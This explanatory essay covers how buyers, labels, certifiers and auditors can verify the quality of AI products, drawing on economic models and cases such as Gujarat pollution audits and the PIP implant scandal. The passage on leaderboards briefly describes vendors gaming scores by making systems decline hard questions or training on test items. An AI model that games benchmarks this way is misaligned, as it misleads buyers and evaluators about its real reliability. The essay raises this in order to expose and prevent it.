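The product may also change after the trial. Epoch AI notes that the makers of AI detectors can update them without notice, and the C.D. Howe Institute recommends regular evaluation for the same reason. A buyer can ask the vendor to keep the tested version available, or keep a few hundred test cases and rerun them after each update. A rerun of 300 cases with no failures would show that the failure rate probably hadn't risen above 1 percent, but it wouldn't rule out a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The buyer should also keep the test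 cases private where possible, so that they don't end up in the next version's training data.

### Second opinions

A buyer who can't check every answer can ask a second AI system the same questions and check only the cases where the two disagree. Suppose each system is wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent. One will be right and the other wrong in 9.5 percent of cases, so a person has to check fewer than one case in ten. Both will be wrong in only 0.25 percent of cases.

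But errors are often not independent. Models from several companies failed some questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that people find easy. If half of each system's errors were shared with the other, both would be wrong in 2.5 percent of cases, ten times as often as if their errors were independent. If they also gave the same wrong answer, the buyer would have no reason to look more closely. A second opinion from a person, or from software that works differently, should help more.

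Cheap second opinions also change how sellers behave. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a single seller who sets prices for a minor and a major treatment and then recommends one of them. The buyer can pay to check the recommendation before accepting it. If checking is too expensive, the buyer often rejects the major treatment out of distrust, even when she needs it, and gains nothing from the market. If checking is free, she gains nothing either, because the seller knows she will check and can charge the full value of the treatment.

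The buyer does best when checking has a moderate cost, because she can then credibly refuse to check, and so refuse to buy, if the major treatment is priced too high. The seller has to cut that price until checking is worthwhile, and the buyer keeps the difference. The seller still cheats occasionally in this equilibrium, since the buyer wouldn't pay to check a seller who was always honest.

Kim concludes that AI tools help buyers by making checks affordable, but that completely free checks would take away buyers' bargaining power. The second conclusion probably depends on the market having only one seller. Where several sellers compete, free checks should push prices down, because no seller could keep all the gains.

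### When a few informed buyers protect the rest

Even a large test is affordable if buyers share the cost. If 1,000 hospitals split the $1.5 million trial, each would pay $1,500. But every hospital would prefer to let the others pay and then read the results. Vendors may also refuse to take part, as the gaps in the Vals study show. Magesh and colleagues found that legal AI products have much more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields.

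Buyers who never test anything can still benefit from those who do. Imagine a vendor with 1,000 customers who each pay $100. Good service costs the vendor $60 per customer and poor service costs $50. Informed customers notice poor service and leave, while the others stay. The vendor's profit depends on how many customers are informed and on whether it can identify them:

| Informed customers | Good service for everyone | Poor service for everyone | Good service for informed customers only |
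|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $49,000 |
| 300 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $47,000 |

If the vendor must treat all 1,000 customers alike, good and poor service are equally profitable when 200 customers are informed. With 300, good service earns more, so the 700 uninformed customers get it too. With only 100, the vendor earns more by losing them and giving the rest poor service. But if the vendor can tell who is informed, it earns most by serving those customers well and cheating everyone else, however many informed customers there are. Kim cites an earlier model in which an expert who can see differences between types of customers cheats only some of them.

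Even when every customer gets the same AI product, one buyer's testing protects another only if they use it for similar work. The AI-text detector Pangram missed 1 percent of the AI-written fiction that imitated an author's style but 25 percent of the scientific writing, so a publisher of novels could test it carefully and be satisfied with results that would be almost useless to a scientific journal.

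Informed buyers also have to act on what they find. Ontario was well placed to protect its doctors because it tested the scribes centrally for many practices. The systems averaged 12 out of 20 points for accurate notes, but accuracy counted for roughly 4 percent of a vendor's total score, according to AI Directory, a website that reported on the audit. A system could therefore do badly on accuracy and still win approval. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, also reported that the auditor criticized the low weighting.

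### When buyers discount claims that are true

Skeptical buyers can make the opposite mistake and reject a product that does what its vendor promises, often because they rely on old test results. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. A buyer who relied on the first figure would then underestimate the success rate of the best available product by a factor of about 16.

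The legal results from the spring of 2024 are just as likely to mislead a law firm today. They are good evidence that vendors exaggerated at the time, but weak evidence about any tool now on sale. Jabarian and Imas likewise consider earlier independent studies of AI detectors out of date.

False claims by other vendors also make true ones harder to believe. If half of the detectors advertised as 98 percent accurate really are and the other half are only 53 percent accurate, a buyer who can't tell them apart should expect about 75 percent accuracy from any of them. The makers of the good detectors then have to charge less because of their competitors' exaggerations. Discussing Workado, an FTC official said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers.

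## Disclosure and quality labels when few buyers can interpret them

A vendor with a good product that buyers doubt can publish proof of its quality. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this practice should spread through a market without a law requiring it, because buyers will take a seller's silence as bad news. Disclosure rules for AI would be unnecessary if this argument held there, but it assumes that buyers understand what vendors publish and notice what they leave out.

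### Why silence should give a bad product away

Suppose five vendors sell software that sorts customer letters, with accuracy rates of 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five rates but not which vendor has which. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 79 percent, from every vendor, so the vendor at 95 gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 75 percent from the other four, so the vendor at 90 publishes too. The average of the silent vendors falls to 70, so the vendor at 80 publishes, and then to 65, so the vendor at 70 does as well. Only the vendor at 60 has not published, and buyers can infer its rate from that.

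Economists call this process unraveling. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions that it needs, and few of them hold well for AI:

| Condition | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Quality is a single, well-defined scale | No. Systems differ in accuracy, speed and safety, and in which tasks they do well |
| Sellers fully know their own quality and buyers don't | Partly. A vendor may not know how often rare failures happen |
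| Disclosure costs nothing | Not for rare failures, which take very large tests to measure |
| There is one seller, or many that don't react to each other | No. A few large vendors watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Often not. A better system adds nothing on an easy task |
| Buyers are alike | No. A publisher of novels and a scientific journal need different things |
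| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful. Many don't know which tests a vendor could have published |
| Buyers know the range of quality on the market | Doubtful. Published scores soon go out of date |

The process stops partway if disclosure is costly. In the example, the vendor at 70 percent raises buyers' expectations by only five points by publishing. If the proof costs more than those five points are worth to the vendor, it doesn't publish, and buyers can't distinguish it from the vendor at 60.

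Sellers also withhold information when disclosing it is cheap. Before a US law required nutrition labels, many makers of higher-fat salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle, and the fattest dressings lost sales once labels became mandatory. Dranove and Jin also report that only about half of American health maintenance organizations, a type of health insurer, voluntarily published quality data. Cost can't be the main reason the others didn't, because some of them collected the data, sent it to the body that publishes it and then asked for it to be withheld.

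Competition may partly explain this. Hotz and Xiao show that when products differ in several ways and buyers want different things, more information can intensify price competition, so even a good firm may prefer not to disclose. In other markets, disclosure can reduce demand for the whole industry. No cigarette maker wanted to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. An AI vendor with unusually few dangerous failures might hesitate to advertise this, because doing so would remind customers that such failures happen.

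### When buyers cannot read what sellers publish

Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, drop the assumption that every customer understands a disclosure. They show that if too few customers understand it, sellers may not disclose voluntarily. In that case, a law that forces sellers to disclose benefits informed customers, harms sellers and makes no difference to uninformed customers.

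The last of these results is discouraging for AI, because the consumer who asks a chatbot about a rash is the person a disclosure law is most meant to help. Uninformed buyers could still gain if disclosure led the vendor to improve a product that everyone uses. Whether disclosure would have this effect depends on how much the vendor earns from quality that only some of its customers recognize.

### A market with two AI vendors

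Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model that incentive in *AI as a Credence Good* with two competing firms. Buyers differ in which firm's interface they prefer, and *t* measures how strong those preferences are. Each firm can offer a basic AI system or upgrade to a more reliable one. The upgrade is worth *v* to every user, but the reliable system is slower, which reduces its value to each user by *ℓ*. The reliable system also costs the firm an extra *c* per sale and a fixed amount *F* to develop.

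The firm with the reliable system can get a truthful certificate, but only a share *λ* of buyers understands it. The others ignore the extra reliability when they choose, although they benefit from it if they buy that system. All buyers notice the delay, so the average buyer sees an advantage of Δ = *λv* − *ℓ*.

If neither firm upgrades, each earns *t*/2. If one does, it can charge a markup of (3*t* + Δ − *c*)/3 and gets a market share of (3*t* + Δ − *c*)/6*t*. Its profit before the fixed cost is the product of the two:

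(3*t* + Δ − *c*)² / 18*t*

If *t* = 1, *v* = 1, *ℓ* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, and the firm spends nothing on making its certificate easier to understand, its profit is (2.7 + *λ*)²/18.

| | 20% of buyers understand | 80% of buyers understand |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the reliable system | 1.17 | 1.37 |
| Price of the basic system | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| Market share of the reliable system | 48% | 58% |
| Profit of the firm that upgrades, before fixed cost | 0.47 | 0.68 |
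| Profit of its rival | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Profit of each firm if neither upgrades | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When only 20 percent of buyers understand the certificate, the firm loses money by upgrading even if development is free. With free development, it breaks even at 30 percent, where the benefit the average buyer sees just covers the delay and the extra running cost.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a quality trap. If development costs 0.1 and *λ* = 0.2, an upgrade would reduce a firm's profit from 0.50 to 0.37, so neither firm upgrades. Yet if one did, 48 percent of buyers would use the reliable system, each with a net benefit of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Their total net benefit would be about 0.34, more than three times the development cost.

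Buyers' limited understanding, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the trap, explains only part of it. In the example, the trap occurs at any development cost up to 0.34 when 20 percent of buyers understand, and at costs from 0.18 to 0.40 when 80 percent do. Even when all buyers understand, it occurs at costs from 0.26 to 0.42. Competition prevents the better firm from charging for the full benefit, so some worthwhile upgrades remain unprofitable.

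The price and profit formulas are correct, but the formula for the benefit to society leaves out a loss. Informed and uninformed buyers divide between the firms at different points, so more people end up with an interface they like less than if all buyers saw the average advantage, as the formula assumes. This loss is *λ*(1 − *λ*)*v*²/4*t*, or 0.04 in both columns of the table. Including it lowers the top of the trap from 0.34 to 0.30 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.36 in the second, so the trap shrinks but doesn't disappear.

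### Three policies that work in different ways

Certificates, liability and minimum standards could each get firms out of the trap, but each changes a different part of the calculation. The last column shows what each would require in the example, starting from *λ* = 0.2 and a development cost of 0.1.

| Policy | What it changes | When a firm upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer certificates | The share of buyers who reward reliability | When about 59% of buyers understand |
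| Liability for failures | The cost of selling an unreliable system | When upgrading saves about 0.39 per sale in expected liability |
| Minimum standard | Which systems firms may sell | At once, and both firms must do it |

In this example, an expected liability of 0.1 per sale would raise the upgrading firm's profit from 0.47 to 0.50 before fixed costs, as would teaching another tenth of buyers to read the certificate. Liability works even if no buyer can read the certificate. So does a minimum standard, but it takes the cheap, fast system away from people who were happy with it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend standards for uses such as medicine, where errors are serious and hard to detect, but not for casual drafting.

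Vendors may resist all three policies. If both firms upgrade, competition passes the benefit on to buyers and each firm earns 0.50 minus its development cost, which is less than it would earn if neither upgraded.

The numbers in the example are illustrative. The model assumes that certificates are true, though whether they are depends on who issues them, and that a firm with a basic system can't pass it off as a reliable one. Buyers who don't understand certificates draw no conclusion from a missing one, so unraveling can't begin among them. Firms in the model choose quality only once, so a vendor can't build a reputation for reliability over time.

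### A simple label in an experiment

A label can also be easy to read but incomplete. In the delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 people could leave judgments about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews to simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent, and three, six or nine of the ten available systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from earlier testing. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing despite poor training data.

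The second and third columns below follow from that design. The last column shows how many more correct answers participants gave, on average, when they could see the scores.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers per ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

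The scores didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. With nine bad systems, the best response to the scores was to stop delegating, because three of the four high-scoring systems were bad and the experimenters expected people to be right on their own about 55 percent of the time. Many participants delegated anyway. An accuracy score is therefore most useful in a market where most products are decent.

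Another 30 people faced nine bad systems but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could tell with certainty which one system was good. They gave about three more correct answers per ten rounds than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions to a system that was right 90 percent of the time, and so lost about five correct answers over 30 rounds. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. The group was small, but the result suggests that some buyers will turn down a good AI system even when they know it is good.

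Participants also learned after every decision whether it was right, which many real users of AI never do. A label might matter more to people without that feedback, but they would also find it harder to spot a misleading label.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

The best-known success for simple labels is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing a grade card after each hygiene inspection, for display in the restaurant's window. Inspectors had visited for years, but customers had not seen the results.

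*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reports that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent, and restaurants with an A began to earn 5 percent more than those with a B. Hygiene scores had previously made no difference to revenue. The fall in admissions mattered most, because the higher scores might have come from more lenient grading.

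That finding has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found in hospital data for 1983 to 2009 that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. The original method also produced nearly the same "effect" in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but it was clear compared with central and northern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too.

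The outbreak seems the more likely explanation, since the decline began years before the grades. It is less certain that kitchens got cleaner, but there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings.

The county also provided a partial test of unraveling, because restaurants in some cities could choose whether to display their card. Scores in those cities rose almost as much as where display was compulsory. This suggests that voluntary disclosure can work when a third party does the testing and everyone uses the same simple format, although restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory.

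How a label looks and where it appears can matter as much as what it contains. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco. When Yelp posted the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A plain warning about the worst restaurants, based on the same scores, reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent.

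### Hospitals that avoided the sickest patients

Labels can also lead sellers to improve the score without improving the service. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on deaths after heart bypass surgery at each hospital. Suppose a hospital operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 10 severely ill patients, of whom 20 percent die. Its overall death rate is 3.8 percent. If it turns away the 10 severely ill patients, the rate falls to 2 percent, although its surgeons are no better.

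The states adjusted the figures for patients' health, but imperfectly. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that hospitals responded by performing fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients, who instead got less effective treatments that did not count toward the score. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

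Other sellers neglected whatever the score left out. A study that Dranove and Jin review found that after the US government began to publish some measures of nursing-home quality, unpublished measures got worse, while the published ones did not improve significantly. Dranove and Jin also report that larger water suppliers in Massachusetts that had to mail contamination reports directly to customers reduced their violations by 30 to 44 percent. Contamination is easier to measure than the quality of care, and a water supplier can't choose its customers to improve its score.

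### Model cards and leaderboards

AI developers disclose quality partly through model cards, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card describes what a model is for, how the developer tested it and where it tends to fail. It can cover many qualities, but readers need to know what each test measures and which tests are missing. It is therefore close to the kind of disclosure that Fishman and Hagerty analyzed. Expert buyers can use a model card, but others may not be able to tell whether it is thorough or just long. Erlei and colleagues note that cards vary widely in how informative and usable they are.

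Leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI systems by test score, are more like the restaurant grades. Almost anyone can read one, so vendors have a stronger reason to do well on it, but also a reason to neglect qualities it doesn't measure, as the nursing homes did.

A leaderboard gives every system the same questions, which avoids one problem of the hospital report cards. But if the score counts only the questions a system answers, a vendor can improve the score by making the system decline the hard ones, much as hospitals turned away the sickest patients. Publishing the share of declined questions alongside the error rate would expose this.

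Cheating and chance can distort leaderboards too. In Chicago, where low test scores had consequences for schools, researchers found serious cheating by teachers or administrators in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. A developer that trains a model on the test questions gains a similar unearned advantage. A system that scores 80 percent on a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a one-point lead may be due to chance.

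The evidence supports a short label in a standard format, shown where the customer chooses a system, with the full model card available to experts. For a legal research tool, the label might give the share of wrong answers and the share of declined questions on a common set of legal tasks. Professional buyers and reviewers could use the model card to check whether the label was misleading.

A law could make such labels compulsory, but its wording would affect how much vendors test. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms gather more information about their products' risks when they are allowed to withhold bad results. Requiring vendors to publish every test they run could therefore lead them to run fewer, especially for rare and embarrassing failures. Requiring them to run specific tests and publish the results would avoid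 this problem for those tests, although vendors might still cut back on others.

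## Certifiers and auditors: who pays them and how that affects their findings

A law can require vendors to run certain tests and publish the results, but someone still has to run the tests honestly. Many industries rely on a certifier, a third party that tests a product or firm and publishes a verdict, or on an audit, in which an outsider examines the firm using information that is not public. Buyers still face a verification problem, because a careful inspection and a careless one produce the same certificate. The certifier's care is therefore itself a credence quality. In most markets, the seller also chooses the certifier and pays its fee.

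### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal almost nothing

Even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a monopoly certifier can earn the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard.

The five vendors in the earlier example sell software that sorts 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of letters correctly. Suppose each has one customer, who pays $1 for every percentage point of accuracy he expects, and only the certifier can prove a vendor's accuracy. The certifier refuses the vendor at 60 percent and gives the other four identical certificates. Customers pay $60 for the uncertified product and $83.75, the average of the other four, for a certified one. The certificate is worth $23.75 to each certified vendor, and the certifier can charge nearly all of that. A customer who buys a certified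 product still doesn't know whether it sorts 70 or 95 percent of letters correctly.

The next table compares the most the certifier can earn in three ways.

| What the certifier publishes | Fee | Vendors who pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | $23.75 each | 4 | $95 |
| Exact scores, with one fee for everyone | $15 each | 3 | $45 |
| Exact scores, with higher fees for higher scores | $10, $20, $30 and $35 | 4 | $95 |

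A certifier that reports exact scores for a single fee earns less because the vendor at 70 gains only $10 from proving its accuracy, while the vendor at 95 gains far more. The last row follows *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023), which proves that banning result-based fees doesn't reduce a certifier's maximum profit, because the certifier can switch to vaguer certificates.

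That result bears on a reform that US reformers proposed after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. They wanted credit rating agencies to charge flat, upfront fees, so that an agency would earn no more from a good rating than from a bad one. The certifier in the last row would gain from inflating scores, since it earns $35 for a score of 95 and $10 for a score of 70, though Pollrich and Strausz leave dishonest scoring out of their model. A flat fee removes the reason to inflate scores but gives the certifier a reason to publish vaguer ones, unless somebody else decides what it must publish.

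Vague certificates are common. According to *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018), certifiers that issue pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost.

The vendors in the example know their own accuracy, but an AI vendor may not know how often its product fails badly. In that case, new testing is the most useful thing a certifier can offer. Celik and Strausz (2026) find in *Informative Certification* that a monopoly certifier will supply too little of it, even if testing costs nothing. A seller who is confident of its quality gains more from a revealing test than a doubtful seller does. If the certifier sells revealing tests to doubtful sellers at a price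 they will accept, confident sellers will want the same deal. The certifier protects its income by making the cheaper test less informative, and in the paper's main numerical example it does no testing at all.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But the certifiers in these models always report truthfully whatever they promised to report. If certifiers can lie or skip the test, competition may instead let sellers shop for the most lenient certifier.

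### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, shopped for lenient auditors. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. Auditors who file false reports can lose their license, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

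Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning.
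- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants that still hired their own auditors. The first two rows below cover particulates, a form of air pollution. "Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

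| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The reform made auditors much more truthful, but they still reported more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

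Some firms worked under both sets of rules, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance for plants under the reform than for other plants. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement, since the same firms evidently reported accurately much more often when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant.

Reported pollution rose under the reform, while actual pollution fell. In a separate survey six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the reform were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

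The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because accurate audits gave a plant a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

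Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because every plant under the reform got the whole package. There is some weaker evidence on individual parts:

| Part of the reform | Problem it addresses | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants choose lenient auditors | None |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Plants pay for a favorable report, or too little for a real one | None for the pool itself, but richer auditors were not automatically more honest |
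| Repeat measurements | Nobody notices false readings | Tentative: auditors of ordinary plants reported more accurately after a recent check |
| Pay for accuracy | Careful work earns nothing extra | Reported pollution jumped when it began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing |

Higher fees, checks and random assignment probably depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the money and invent the readings. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose whom to rehire. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

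Checking even one report in five deters auditors from falsifying many reports. If an auditor falsifies reports on ten plants, and each report has a 20 percent chance of being checked, the chance that none is checked is only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰).

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the cost figure omits some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. They also warn that auditors and checkers might begin to collude over time. Their study is still the best evidence available on how to pay auditors, because it measured both what auditors reported and what the plants actually emitted.

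### Why untrustworthy websites wanted a privacy seal

Audits were mandatory for Gujarat's plants, but many certificates are voluntary, so the certifier judges only those who apply. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked the sites with TRUSTe's seal against independent ratings of website safety. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, and a significant difference remained among complex commercial sites.

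This result could have come from which sites applied for the seal, even if the seal made no site worse. A well-known retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site can benefit from the reputation of the honest sites that display the same seal. Suppose 40 of 1,000 websites are dubious, and half of these apply for a seal, compared with a fifth of the 960 honest sites. If the certifier accepts all 20 dubious applicants and all 192 honest ones, 9.4 percent of the sites with a seal are dubious, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. To make the two groups equally trustworthy, the certifier would have to reject 12 of the 20 dubious applicants without rejecting any honest ones.

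TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. In the example, a 12 percent refusal rate means about 25 refusals, more than enough to exclude every dubious site if all of them were among those refused. Refusals made at random would leave the share of dubious sites unchanged. A certifier's refusal rate therefore shows little about its quality unless buyers know whom it refused.

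TRUSTe's point about scope was fairer, since its standards covered privacy and a site can meet them while being untrustworthy in other ways. But visitors may well have read the seal as a general sign of trustworthiness. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a summary of his research, Edelman also noted that an issuer is unlikely to set tough rules when it earns money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

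### What a certifier owed to patients with faulty implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold almost a million breast implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. Many contained a cheap, unapproved gel instead of the medical silicone described in the company's files. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and later its implant design. According to *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, a report in the French medical newspaper *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, TÜV inspected PIP 13 times without finding a breach of the rules, and there were an estimated 400,000 victims. The French regulator uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

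PIP went bankrupt that month, so patients sued the certifier. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV owed them anything. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court found TÜV liable in 2013, while every German court that had ruled by then on the matter had not. ("Notified body" is the EU's term for an outside assessor that a member state has approved.)

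In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the EU's highest court confirmed in 2017 that the certifier's role is to protect the people who use the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from the certifier (Palmer and Campbell, 2017). A certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements.

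France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, applied that test in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors said they had checked the purchasing department. TÜV argued that spotting the mismatch would have required a complex comparison of orders, stocks and production, which an auditor had no reason to attempt without grounds for suspicion. The court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit.

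The court upheld TÜV's liability but told a lower court to reconsider the period that liability covered. PIP began using the cheap gel in late 2002, and the appeal court had found that auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004, so it could not hold them liable for implants sold as far back as 2001. A certifier in this position owes patients a reasonable response to warning signs, not a guarantee of the product, and many patients can enforce that duty only years after the harm.

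### What certificates for ordinary AI products cover

The best-known certificate for AI companies covers less than its name suggests. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that requires an organization to assign responsibilities for its AI work, assess risks, keep records, monitor its systems and correct problems. An auditor checks that this management process exists and that people follow it.

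The standard sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate, so two vendors can hold the certificate even if one's product makes ten times as many mistakes as the other's. The certificate also applies only to the activities named in it, which may not include the product a customer is buying. It still has some use, because a vendor that records failures is more likely to have evidence for its claims. But PIP's quality system was certified too, and the certificate didn't show what the company put in its implants.

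The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk. These must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level in the instructions. Yet for most of them the developer does the assessment itself:

| Type of AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | The outside assessor for that product |
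| Remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data | The developer, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise generally an outside assessor |
| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam grading and credit scoring | The developer |
| Most other AI, such as office assistants | Nobody, under these rules |

When the Act requires an outside assessor, the developer can usually choose which one to hire. That is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although the assessor needs official approval and must be independent of the developer.

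The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Under the later dates, a customer buying a hiring tool today could not assume that the developer had done even its own assessment.

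Compulsory outside audits can also be ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Cost, incumbents and outdated checklists

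Good certification is expensive. The Gujarat reform nearly doubled the price of an audit. An AI certifier would have to run the same $1.5 million trial as a buyer to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The expense is a strong argument against certifying every AI product, but it is a weaker argument against certifying products whose mistakes are serious and hard to notice, or products with many customers who can share the cost of one test.

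The cost of certification may protect large companies from new competitors. A test that costs $100,000 adds $1 per customer for a vendor with 100,000 customers and $1,000 per customer for a vendor with 100. Charging fees in proportion to sales would reduce that difference. A trusted certificate may also help new vendors, since customers have few other reasons to believe a company they have never heard of. But TRUSTe's experience suggests that dubious companies will want the same help, so the certifier can't support newcomers by applying looser standards to them.

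The objection that checklists lag behind the technology is harder to answer. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates normally last three years, with yearly visits, but a vendor may replace the model behind its product several times before the certificate expires. A certificate of performance could name the version tested and expire when the vendor changes it. Much of the retesting could be automated, at least for tasks with known answers. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose revocable certificates for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods online). These might state what data an agent collects or which tools it can use. Such facts are easier to keep up to date than a claim that the agent makes good decisions, because testing that claim requires someone to keep writing new tests.

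### How to design a certifier

The evidence for the first three features below comes mainly from Gujarat, where they worked in combination, so a law with only one of them might achieve little.

A public body, or another organization that doesn't depend on the vendors, should choose the certifier at random from a qualified pool, so that vendors can't shop for a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as auditors of complex AI systems probably do.

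Vendors can fund certification through a common pool, but the certifier's fee should cover the full cost of testing and stay the same whatever the verdict. The body that assigns certifiers should also decide which results they publish, since a certifier on a flat fee may otherwise prefer vague certificates. Extra pay for accuracy seems worthwhile where a second tester can measure it.

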